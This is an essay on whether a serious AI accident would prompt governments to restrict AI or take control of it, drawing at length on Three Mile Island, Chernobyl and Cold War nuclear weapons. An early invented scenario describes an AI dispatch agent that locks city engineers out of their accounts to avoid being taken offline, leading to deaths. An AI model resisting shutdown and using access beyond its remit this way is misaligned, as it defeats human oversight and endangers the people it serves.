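# Would a Serious AI Accident Lead Governments to Restrict AI or to Take Control of It?

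## The question, and what counts as restriction and as state control

Governments have responded to accidents with dangerous technologies in two broad ways. They may restrict the activity with stricter rules, licences or bans, so that less of it happens or it costs more. Or they may let it continue and increase their own control over it. Nuclear technology offers an example of each. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, killed and injured nobody, according to American Heritage, but many people blame it for stalling the American nuclear power industry. During the Cold War, the American military lost several hydrogen bombs in crashes and in-flight emergencies, but the United States kept its arsenal.

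The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. If a leading company's AI system caused serious unintended harm, would governments restrict the development of such systems or take control of it?

### What an AI accident is

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues something its developers did not intend. An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes and that nobody intended, unlike an attack by a person who uses AI as a tool.

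In an invented case, a frontier lab sells an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to a city, which uses it to run its ambulance dispatch software. In training, the agent scored well whenever it kept services online. When the city's engineers try to take the dispatch system down one night to repair a fault, the agent therefore locks them out of their accounts. The fault spreads, ambulances drive to the wrong addresses for nine hours, and people die. Neither the lab nor the city intended this. It would have been an attack if a criminal gang had instructed the agent to lock the engineers out, and an accident without misalignment if the agent had merely misread a street index.

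Some writers use these words more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, reserves "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It classes harm that the system did not foresee as a "mistake", as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also separates "accident" from misalignment. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses the broader sense, which covers any harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The broader sense suits a question about governments better because, on the morning after the ambulance failure, ministers won't know what the agent "knew", only how many people died, whose model it was, and that nobody seems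 to have ordered what it did.

Calling something an accident doesn't settle who is to blame for it. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that the word absolves developers who should have known better. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes seems right. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a death that nobody intended but for which somebody was still to blame. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first pointed to the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors.

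How much harm makes an accident serious is a matter of judgment. California's SB 53, an AI safety law of 2025, offers one benchmark. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), a risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Near misses are a separate category. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* distinguishes AI incidents, where harm has happened, from AI hazards, where it could have.

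### How much, and in whose hands

Restriction concerns how much AI work a government allows, and how slow or expensive it makes the work it allows. State control concerns who decides what to build and release, and who physically holds the systems. A government can change either one a lot without changing the other.

Restriction means rules, licences, bans or pauses that reduce an activity or make it slower and more expensive. State control means that a government decides how to build, hold and use a technology, whether or not it owns the company developing it. State control includes custody, which covers who physically holds a dangerous thing and who may authorise its use. A government may restrict a technology, take control of it, do both or do neither, and the ambulance case can illustrate these four outcomes.

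| | The company decides and holds the model | The government decides or holds the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The work goes on at much the same pace** | Little change: the lab pays compensation, repairs the agent and trains its next model on schedule | State control with the work continuing: the lab trains its next model in a secure facility, and officials choose who may use it |
| **The work slows or shrinks** | Restriction in private hands: the lab needs a licence for every large model, and the licence takes two years | State control with the work cut back: the government takes custody of the model and allows only a few experiments on it |

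Three Mile Island belongs under restriction in private hands, since electricity companies kept owning and running reactors under heavier rules. The hydrogen bombs belong under state control with the work continuing. State control with the work cut back would include a government seizing a model to keep it switched off. This might be less common, because a government that takes something over usually wants to use it.

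Nationalisation, where the state buys or confiscates a company, is only one form of state control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists two others for AI: a separate government project and a partnership between government and companies. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the American labs, uses the term for a range of policies that give a government control over companies that stay privately owned. One of its authors added in a comment that the US government could have a great deal of control over AI for cyber operations and weapons while owning little or nothing of the labs and leaving their commercial products mostly alone.

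*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the word "nationalization" hides the real issue, which is who holds the models, who authorizes their release, and who has the final say over their use. It predicts that American control would grow in stages. The government would first use reporting duties and tests to see more of what the labs do, then require its permission for some training and releases, and then bring the labs' work into classified programmes. Formal seizure would come only if all these steps failed, or in a crisis.

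Restriction and state control can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially when officials hold a veto. Control begins when officials can tell a company what to do as well as refuse it permission. A nuclear regulator only restricts, because it can refuse a licence but cannot make an electricity company build a reactor, and the company keeps the reactor it builds. In mid-2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily limit access to a model called Fable 5, over a suspected way around the model's safeguards. By this test that was restriction, because officials only refused something. But according to The Cairo Review, they gave no evidence or specifics, and agencies, cloud providers and the White House seem to have improvised the decision. A government that can stop any release without giving reasons is close to deciding which models a lab builds.

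A simple contrast between restriction and state control leaves out self-regulation, in which an industry sets and checks its own safety rules, with or without government backing. Accidents often lead to self-regulation, partly because most of the people who understand the technology work in the industry. Even after the Three Mile Island accident, federal officials developed the new safety standards together with industry representatives, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*.

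Much of the existing law on frontier labs is already of this kind. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill does not set standards for the framework, and that amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Companies also act before any law compels them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was preparing a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. It also quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several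 states. Self-regulation of this sort leaves the labs in charge and the pace of work about the same, so it looks like little change in the table. But it can still alter what happens inside a lab and reduce the pressure on legislators to do more.

### The argument since 2022

People who worry about AI were arguing about the likely response to an accident well before the current generation of models. They often call such an accident a warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that is supposed to show everyone how dangerous AI is. In June 2022 a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, disputed the writer David Chapman's pessimistic view of warning shots. The pessimists argued that governments lost interest in pandemics after COVID killed millions of people, so an AI disaster would teach them nothing either.

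lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, answered with Three Mile Island. Activists had said for years that nuclear power was unsafe, and nuclear scientists had replied that a meltdown was impossible. Then a reactor melted down. It did not demonstrably kill anyone, and still the activists won regulation so heavy that new American plants stopped making economic sense. Why did COVID have no such effect? Because people treat a pandemic as a natural event, lc argued, whereas a nuclear accident gives the public, the press and politicians a company and an industry to blame. AI would be like the reactor. If the press could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company's AI lab, the result would be a near shutdown of AI research.

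The point about blame is a good one, and it holds for much smaller accidents, since everyone in the ambulance case would know whose agent it was. The historical argument is weaker. American Heritage notes that orders for new American reactors had almost ceased before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have done all the damage that lc attributes to it. Near its end, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* also predicts that the long-term response to an AI catastrophe would resemble the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a new security department and much larger budgets and powers for the intelligence agencies. This fits poorly with the comparison to Three Mile Island, because a larger security state would not necessarily want less AI.

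The most relevant objection came from a commenter, burmesetheater, who suggested that nuclear power might be the wrong example because the military side of nuclear technology "seems to have enjoyed general immunity against real regulation". By analogy, an AI accident might lead governments to ban the public from buying GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, while the labs kept working towards human-level AI. No one answered the point about military immunity, though lc replied to other parts of the comment with a scenario in which a company's agents kill large numbers of people, the company closes its AI research and Congress sets up an agency like the one that approves medicines.

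The example of nuclear bombs deserves serious consideration, but it isn't decisive as it stands, because the state owned the bombs before it lost any of them. That governments kept the bombs is evidence of what they do with a dangerous thing they already hold and badly want. It is weaker evidence of what they do when a private company has the accident. Much therefore depends on whether governments would see a frontier model as more like a power station or a weapon. Another commenter in the thread, TekhneMakre, thought AI looked like "the next big superweapon" and pointed out that the nuclear arms race came before the regulation of nuclear plants.

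A government can regulate nuclear reactors while it stockpiles warheads, because the two are separate objects. Civilian and military AI are much less separate. The Cairo Review relays reports that in June 2026 the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Fable 5, the model the government limited access to, was a public version of Mythos. An accident with a model of this kind would give officials a reason to restrict it, but would also remind them why they want to use it themselves.

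### What it would do to the pace of AI

Many people who fear advanced AI hope that an accident would at least delay its development. That depends heavily on whether governments respond by restricting AI or by taking control of it.

Restriction would probably slow AI development, because a lab that needs a licence for each large model trains fewer of them. Commenters in the 2022 thread made the main arguments about how much it would slow. TekhneMakre pointed out that chips are on general sale and code is easy to share, so researchers could regroup under another name or in another country. lc replied that moving abroad rarely works for anything complicated, because the researchers lose their funding. anonymousaisafety traced the disagreement to hardware, saying that regulation will work if advanced AI needs specialised hardware that only very large corporations can afford, but not if anyone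 can build it on an old laptop.

It is uncertain whether state control would slow AI development or speed it up. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what the United States could do if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of its economy on AI as it spent on the Apollo programme at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, such a project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as went into GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the chips alone would gain about a year. These are estimates of computing power, and they assume plentiful money and political support. Berg and Ho also warn that a war might cut off the supply of chips, and that very large training runs require a series of trial runs that take time regardless of budget.

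State control could also unintentionally slow the work down, because a single state project may do worse than the best of several competing companies. The Cairo Review suggests that a nationalised lab in China could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to the state's computers.

AI development could also continue out of sight. Jackson Wagner, another participant in the 2022 thread, expected a warning shot to shut down the most advanced projects, after which others would start up, perhaps abroad or in secret. If a government moved a lab's work into a classified programme, the lab would stop releasing new models, as it would under a ban, and outsiders might not be able to tell for some time which had happened.

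## Three Mile Island and the American nuclear industry

### What happened, and the harm it did

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the newer of the two reactors on Three Mile Island, and the water cooling the core began to escape. No instrument in the control room directly showed whether the valve was open. Alarms sounded all at once, with nothing to distinguish the urgent ones. One gauge led the operators to worry that the system held too much water when it held too little. They overrode safety equipment that could have limited the damage. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

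Nobody knew at the time how badly the reactor core was damaged. Officials spent five days debating whether to evacuate the area, without reliable information about the state of the reactor. Walker (2004) concluded in *Three Mile Island* that the governor of Pennsylvania would have ordered a full evacuation if the experts had understood the extent of the damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, sponsored that history. Engineers first lowered a camera into the core in 1982 and found strong evidence of melting only in 1985.

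The accident released very little dangerous radiation. The core held an estimated 64 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, one of the more hazardous substances in a reactor, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, according to NRC figures quoted in *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident*. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

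Some researchers have disputed this. In 1997 a team at the University of North Carolina reanalysed data from an earlier study and concluded that the accident had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. But a University of Pittsburgh team followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, and by 1998 the number of cancers among them was almost exactly the number expected without an accident. The second study seems more convincing because it covers enough time for cancers that develop slowly to appear.

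The government was responding to an accident that had terrified people without measurably hurting them. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near meltdown, had added to the fear by opening in more than six hundred cinemas less than two weeks before the accident.

A near miss had produced no such response. In 1977 a similar chain of events began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak by closing another valve. Neither the NRC nor Babcock and Wilcox, the company that designed both reactors, gave other plants an effective warning. An engineer also wrote a report that year on how the gauge could mislead operators. The company and the NRC both received drafts, but neither pursued it.

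### The investigation and the licensing pause

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months to investigate the accident. The White House excluded anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment had been good enough to keep the accident minor, but that people had turned it into a major one. It found that operators had shallow training, that managers hadn't collected or acted on information about safety problems, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

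The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also judged that the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively. According to Walker, the commission proposed replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter refused, partly because key members of Congress didn't support the idea. Instead, he gave the chairman more power and removed the sitting chairman. The White House fully endorsed 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations.

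The commission seriously considered recommending a much harsher measure, a moratorium on new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and best-known critic of nuclear power, complained that the report had "no teeth".

Meanwhile the NRC had stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what to change. Carter supported the pause but urged the agency to end it within six months. He called nuclear power a source of "last resort" and said in the same statement the country did not have "the luxury of abandoning" it. Oil prices were rising, people feared petrol shortages, and companies expected to finish 38 new reactors by the end of 1982. The halt in operating licences lasted ten months, according to *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the federal Energy Information Administration.

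Carter's position shows how much the need for a technology can limit restrictions on it, even in a civilian industry. His advisers knew the accident had strengthened opponents of nuclear power, and they feared a rival for the Democratic nomination would exploit it. They still advised him to keep supporting new reactors.

### New rules, and who could say no

The new requirements outlasted the short pause. Within months, an NRC task force called for instruments showing the water level in the core and the position of the valve that had stuck, and for better control of the hydrogen that a damaged core gives off. The agency put direct telephone lines into every plant and expanded a programme to keep an inspector at each one. Senior operators faced stricter licensing and did more of their training on simulators. In November 1980 the NRC gathered the required changes into a long document, NUREG-0737,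 which the utilities that owned the plants had to work through reactor by reactor.

For a utility with a half-built plant, this could mean redesigning parts it had already built. Walker found that the new regulations added significantly to the cost of plants under construction and in operation. Some people in the industry feared that a hastily written "big shopping list" of rules would end up "killing nuclear power".

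The rules on emergency planning were more unusual, because they gave power to people outside the NRC. The agency drew a zone of about ten miles around each plant, where an accident might expose people directly to radiation, and another of about fifty miles, where it might contaminate food. In August 1980 it ruled that it would not issue a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. An evacuation needs local police, roads, schools and buses, so a state or county that opposed a reactor could refuse to help with the plan, and the reactor might never open.

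Both the industry and Congress foresaw this. Several members of Congress urged the NRC not to give local governments such a veto. Others proposed that the federal government write the plans itself wherever a state refused. The Senate narrowly rejected that idea three times in July 1979, on the grounds that it would intrude on work that states had always done. So the NRC issued its rule and said it hoped local officials would act as "partners".

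The Long Island Lighting Company was building a reactor at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York. In 1983 the county decided that its residents could not evacuate safely along the island's few roads, and it refused to take part in any emergency plan. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The company wrote its own plan, and the argument over whether that could be enough went on for years, while the plant's cost passed $5 billion.

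The NRC eventually granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, but the plant shut two months later and never restarted. By then the company had agreed to give it up to the state, which wanted to close it.

The county's refusal to cooperate was enough to stop Shoreham, and no official had to declare the plant unsafe. Shoreham isn't typical, though. At the end of 1978, American utilities had 125 reactors on order or under construction, by a count from the agency's yearly figures, and 51 of them later received full-power licences. Most local governments either cooperated or held out for less than six years.

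### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities acted before the government had finished its work. Within two weeks of the accident, their chief executives formed a committee, which soon created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and rate every plant. INPO opened in January 1980 with $11 million a year from the utilities and plans for a staff of two hundred.

One of the executives' motives was fear of each other's mistakes, because one more serious accident, at the worst-run plant, could have destroyed the whole industry. They also wanted to keep the NRC out of their offices, and hoped better management would reduce what they called the "intrusion of government and prescriptive regulation". The inspectors soon found that top managers often did not know about safety problems in their own plants.

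INPO could not close a reactor, but it rated plants and put pressure on the executives of those that did badly, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment". The utilities also had a financial reason to cooperate. They insured their plants through a jointly owned mutual company, so one utility's accident could cost all the others, and the insurer covered only INPO members.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO worked alongside the regulator. In 1987 inspectors found that operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the utility's board until it replaced the company's top executives. Embarrassment probably would not have achieved as much if the NRC had not already closed the plant. This matters for AI because the accord that leading AI companies made with the White House in 2026 resembles INPO in some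 ways.

Plants did eventually run better after the reforms, but the improvement took a long time. The average American reactor produced 64.5% of its maximum possible output in 1978, 57.4% in 1987 and 88.1% in 2000. Other measures, such as the number of emergency shutdowns, improved steadily from the mid-1980s. Walker credits the reforms with much of the improvement, but the delay makes it hard to say how much INPO contributed.

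### How much of the decline the accident caused

American utilities ordered no reactors in 1979 or for more than two decades afterwards. Some researchers blame the accident at Three Mile Island. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the United States was on course for 1,000 reactors by 2000 when the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths.

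The yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration tell against this.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| **1979 (accident)** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
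| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Orders for new American reactors fell from 42 in 1973 to 2 in 1978, so the collapse was almost complete before the accident at Three Mile Island. The government had also lowered its forecasts. In early 1973 it predicted 1,000 reactors, but by 1978 the Department of Energy expected 500 at most and perhaps only about 200.

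The nuclear industry's trouble began with the oil crisis of late 1973. Expensive oil raised utilities' fuel bills and worsened inflation, which made borrowing more expensive, and the recession that followed slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Industry executives had expected expensive oil to help nuclear power, but the crisis hurt reactors more than coal plants because reactors cost more to build. In the second half of 1974 alone, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects, according to a government study quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

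Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that 40% of the American reactors cancelled between 1960 and 2010 were cancelled before the accident. Their earlier essay, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), describes the economic pressures on utilities at more length. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, when growth fell to around 3%. Utilities normally like to have 15 to 20% more generating capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. With that much spare capacity, they had little reason to start reactors that would take most of a decade to build. Interest rates then peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which was disastrous for utilities with reactors under construction.

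The utilities' own explanations support the same conclusion. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, after spending about $10 billion on them. The Energy Information Administration collected their reasons, often more than one per reactor. Lower forecasts of demand contributed to about half the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, and changing regulations to 37, but no utility named regulations as the only cause. This is fairly strong evidence, since a company that has just lost money on an unfinished reactor has a motive to blame the government. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also listed weaker growth in demand first among five main reasons.

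But the 1983 study noted that new rules made construction slower and more expensive, which could make a coal plant the cheaper choice or leave a utility unable to finance its reactor. A company that wrote "financial constraints" on the form might have been short of money partly because of the NRC's rules.

The accident's effect seems easiest to see in construction times. Among reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, the quickest took about five years to build. The minimum rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. Koomey and Hultman suggest that these plants were just far enough along in 1979 for the new rules to hurt, whereas builders could still change the plans for later ones. They call this only suggestive, because utilities with too much capacity were also deliberately slowing construction. Costs had also been rising quickly before 1979, partly because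 companies had begun building reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. France, Germany and Britain had delays and rising costs too, without any comparable accident.

Rules were tightening before the accident. In 1971 environmental groups won a court ruling that forced federal regulators to examine every plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly, and in 1976 California banned new reactor sites until someone solved the problem of nuclear waste. Opponents had also become organised and skilled at using licensing hearings.

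The yearly figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancellations the accident might explain. Utilities cancelled about 6% of their unfinished reactors each year between 1974 and 1978, and about 11% a year between 1979 and 1984. At the earlier rate, they would have cancelled about 33 reactors in those six years, but they cancelled 60. The extra 27 make up a little over a fifth of the 124 reactors cancelled up to 2003.

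The accident probably didn't cause all 27 of these cancellations, because very high interest rates and a second oil shock came at the same time. It could have caused more than 27 if cancellations would otherwise have slowed. Perhaps the fairest guess is that it caused between a tenth and a fifth of all cancellations, and very little of the collapse in orders.

It is harder to explain why orders never recovered. Walker thinks that new orders were inconceivable after the accident, and quotes an industry leader who said that no executive would place one "unless he wanted to be certified or committed". By 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was calling nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider". But utilities had so much spare capacity that hardly any would have ordered a reactor in the early 1980s even without the accident. The accident's effect after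 that is less clear. Without it, a calmer public and more predictable rules might have led some utilities to order reactors again in the 1990s. But gas was becoming a cheap alternative, and a 1978 law had opened the market to independent power companies, whose investors had to bear the risk of a reactor's cost overruns. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these other forces together mattered more than the accident, and they seem right.

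This weakens lc's 2022 argument from Three Mile Island that a single accident can make an industry uneconomic. The new rules fell on companies that already had too many power stations and were looking for reasons to stop building. Customers want much more of what frontier labs sell, so labs facing similar rules would have far more reason to pay for compliance and carry on.

### How long the restriction lasted

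The existing reactors recovered well. Between 1978 and 1990, the number of US reactors with full-power licences rose from 70 to 112, and nuclear power's share of the country's electricity rose from 12.5% to 19%. The restriction made reactors slower and more expensive to finish, but the country more than doubled the electricity it got from them over the same period.

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island faced more obstacles than most. It was closed for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC ordered it to stay closed. Residents sued to make the NRC consider the psychological stress of a restart. They won in a lower court in 1982 but lost in the Supreme Court the next year. The company made things worse for itself when two supervisors cheated on their licensing exams, and when it pleaded guilty to giving false information about leak tests at the other reactor. In May 1985 the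 NRC finally voted four to one to allow a restart. When the reactor started up that October, only about fifty people came to protest.

Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, Unit 1, ran for another 34 years after it restarted in 1985. Its owner shut it in September 2019, although its licence had 15 years left. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and weak growth in demand among the reasons for early reactor closures across the country.

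New construction stopped for much longer. The NRC issued its last two construction permits of that era in 1979 and did not license another new reactor until 2012. Part of the delay came from the licensing process. In a report on how to revive the industry, GAO found that an outmoded process and unexpected interventions by state agencies and public interest groups had pushed up costs. The NRC wanted to simplify the process and approve standard designs in advance, but Congress had not yet passed the necessary laws.

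The federal government is now pushing hard to expand nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The Department of Energy is also lending up to $4.4 billion to reopen three closed plants, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). They are Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center. No commercial reactor anywhere is known to have returned to service after decommissioning began. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, says all three restarts follow one federal playbook.

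The main change was in demand. The three plants had closed because their electricity was too expensive to sell, but two of them now have contracts with large technology companies that will pay extra for electricity to run data centres. The growth of AI has therefore caused part of the revival of American nuclear power.

Palisades is furthest along. Its operator paused fuel loading in September 2026 after a fuel assembly tilted out of position, but has since finished loading. The plant was in cold shutdown on 30 November, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). It had not yet resumed producing electricity.

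*NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC found restarting the Three Mile Island reactor would have no significant effect on the environment. Federal officials told a public meeting in July that the reactor should be producing electricity by the middle of 2027, though *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (The Express, 2026) reported that some local people were still worried. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has criticised reactor safety since the early 1970s, told the Associated Press that the restarts are risky. Most American plants date from between 1970 and 1990, and their designers planned for the floods and storms of that time. Lyman thinks the owners could make the old plants safe if they spent enough, but that they have not yet done so.

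## Chernobyl and Fukushima: how countries reacted differently

Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are better guides than Three Mile Island to why one government restricts a technology after an accident and another does not, because Three Mile Island mostly changed policy in one country. Each of the two later accidents frightened people in dozens of countries in the same few weeks, and their governments responded very differently to much the same news.

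On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine ran a badly planned test of its emergency electricity supply. They had switched off safety systems and pulled out almost all the control rods. The reactor's Soviet design, the RBMK, had a serious flaw that made the nuclear reaction speed up when the cooling water turned to steam. Power surged, explosions tore the reactor open, and the graphite inside burned for more than a week. Wind carried the fallout over much of Europe. The CIA's *The Soviet Nuclear Power Program After the Chernobyl Accident* (1987) puts early deaths at 31 and the official number of evacuees at about 135,000. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) cites a World Health Organization estimate that radiation would eventually kill about 2,200 of the 200,000 clean-up workers.

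### Western Europe after Chernobyl

Italy went furthest after Chernobyl. In November 1987 Italians voted in a referendum against laws that supported nuclear power, and the government closed the last reactors by 1990 and built no more. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) calls this the most direct case of Chernobyl's influence, because the accident "fundamentally delegitimized nuclear energy as a political option" there. The decision also cost Italy little, at least at first, because reactors supplied less than 5% of its electricity. The country could burn more oil and gas and buy power from France and Switzerland, much of it nuclear.

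A later Italian government planned to return to nuclear power, but voters rejected the plan by a huge majority in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government approved a draft law to allow new reactors, but Italy still has none running.

West Germany received fallout too, but its government kept the reactors. Chancellor Helmut Kohl set up a federal ministry for the environment and nuclear safety within six weeks of the accident, nine days before a state election in Lower Saxony. Utilities finished several reactors that were already well advanced but ordered no more. The opposition Social Democrats changed their position more than the government did. They had supported nuclear power when they governed, but in August 1986 they voted to abandon it within ten years. They didn't win a national election until 1998, and in 2000 their coalition with the Greens agreed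 a gradual phase-out with the utilities. Chernobyl therefore contributed to restriction in Germany, but only after fourteen years and a change of government.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, prompted by Three Mile Island, and parliament then promised to close every reactor by 2010. Csereklyei summarises work by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that there would have been no referendum without the American accident, and that the parties' short-term interests did much to bring it about. Chernobyl dropped heavy fallout on Sweden itself and public pressure was immense, but Nohrstedt found that the ruling coalition took no decision to speed up the phase-out. Parliament did vote in 1988 to close two reactors early, but the main parties abandoned that plan in 1991. Reactors supplied about half of Sweden's electricity, so closing them would be expensive. In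 2010, ten of the twelve were still running, and parliament voted to allow replacements. Six run today, and the government wants more.

France kept building reactors after Chernobyl. It had little oil or gas of its own, and its state-owned utility had begun ordering reactors in large batches after the 1973 oil crisis. By the mid-1980s, nuclear power produced 65 to 70% of the country's electricity. France had 43 reactors in 1985 and has 57 now. It started building only two between 1986 and 2007, but the utility already had more capacity than it needed and sometimes had to reduce its reactors' output.

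### The Soviet Union: tighter control and fewer reactors

The Soviet state already owned its entire nuclear industry, so it had no company to take over. It tightened its control all the same.

Until 1986 several bodies shared responsibility for Soviet nuclear power stations. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building designed and built them, and the Ministry of Power ran most of them, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name was deliberately dull, also made the country's nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)* explains.

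On 3 July 1986 the Politburo, the small committee that governed the Soviet Union, heard the results of the official inquiry. According to the working record (CPSU Politburo, 1986), the inquiry's head, Boris Shcherbina, acknowledged "serious flaws in the design of the reactor" but put most of the blame on the operators. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to know who had approved nuclear plants in densely populated areas. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records his complaint that officials had "gagged" Nikolai Dollezhal, the original designer of the RBMK reactor. In a 1979 article Dollezhal had warned about the effects of a large nuclear programme in the European part of the country and suggested grouping reactors in large, remote complexes.

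Later that month the Politburo dismissed the head of the nuclear safety committee, a leading reactor designer and several other officials. It created a Ministry of Atomic Energy to run all the nuclear plants. The Communist Party also began sending people from its central staff to every power station, a job it had previously left to local party officials. In 1989 the government merged the new ministry with the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, so a single ministry ran both the power stations and the weapons plants.

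The changes of 1986 were clearly a response to the accident, but the government may have merged the two ministries mainly to save money. By 1989 the Cold War was ending, military orders for the nuclear institutes were declining, and the government was cutting the number of ministries. The merger also did not obviously improve safety, since the Ministry of Medium Machine Building had overseen the design of the RBMK.

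No Soviet leader intended to build fewer reactors after Chernobyl. The government hurried to restart two of the plant's surviving reactors by the end of 1986, partly to prove that nuclear power was still reliable. In June 1987 the CIA expected the nuclear programme to continue almost as planned, with the accident preventing only three or four of the 35 reactors due between 1986 and 1990. It forecast a "minor domestic backlash", arguing that antinuclear movements like those in the West "are not possible in the USSR".

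Gorbachev's policy of openness, glasnost, was making this reading of the Soviet Union out of date, though it had been reasonable for earlier years. People were now free to criticise the nuclear industry in public, and did. Time's *Pulling the Plug On a Nuke* relayed a Soviet newspaper's report that the government had spent $43 million on a plant at Krasnodar, then scrapped it simply because residents opposed it. Fierce protests took place in some two dozen other places.

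The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that in December 1988 the minister, Nikolai Lukonin, listed six abandoned projects, including plants near Minsk and Odessa. He attributed the cancellations to earthquake risk and the stricter standards introduced after Chernobyl, while official newspapers had blamed several of them on public opposition. Both explanations could be true, and citing the new standards may have let Lukonin avoid admitting that he had given in to opposition from residents of Krasnodar.

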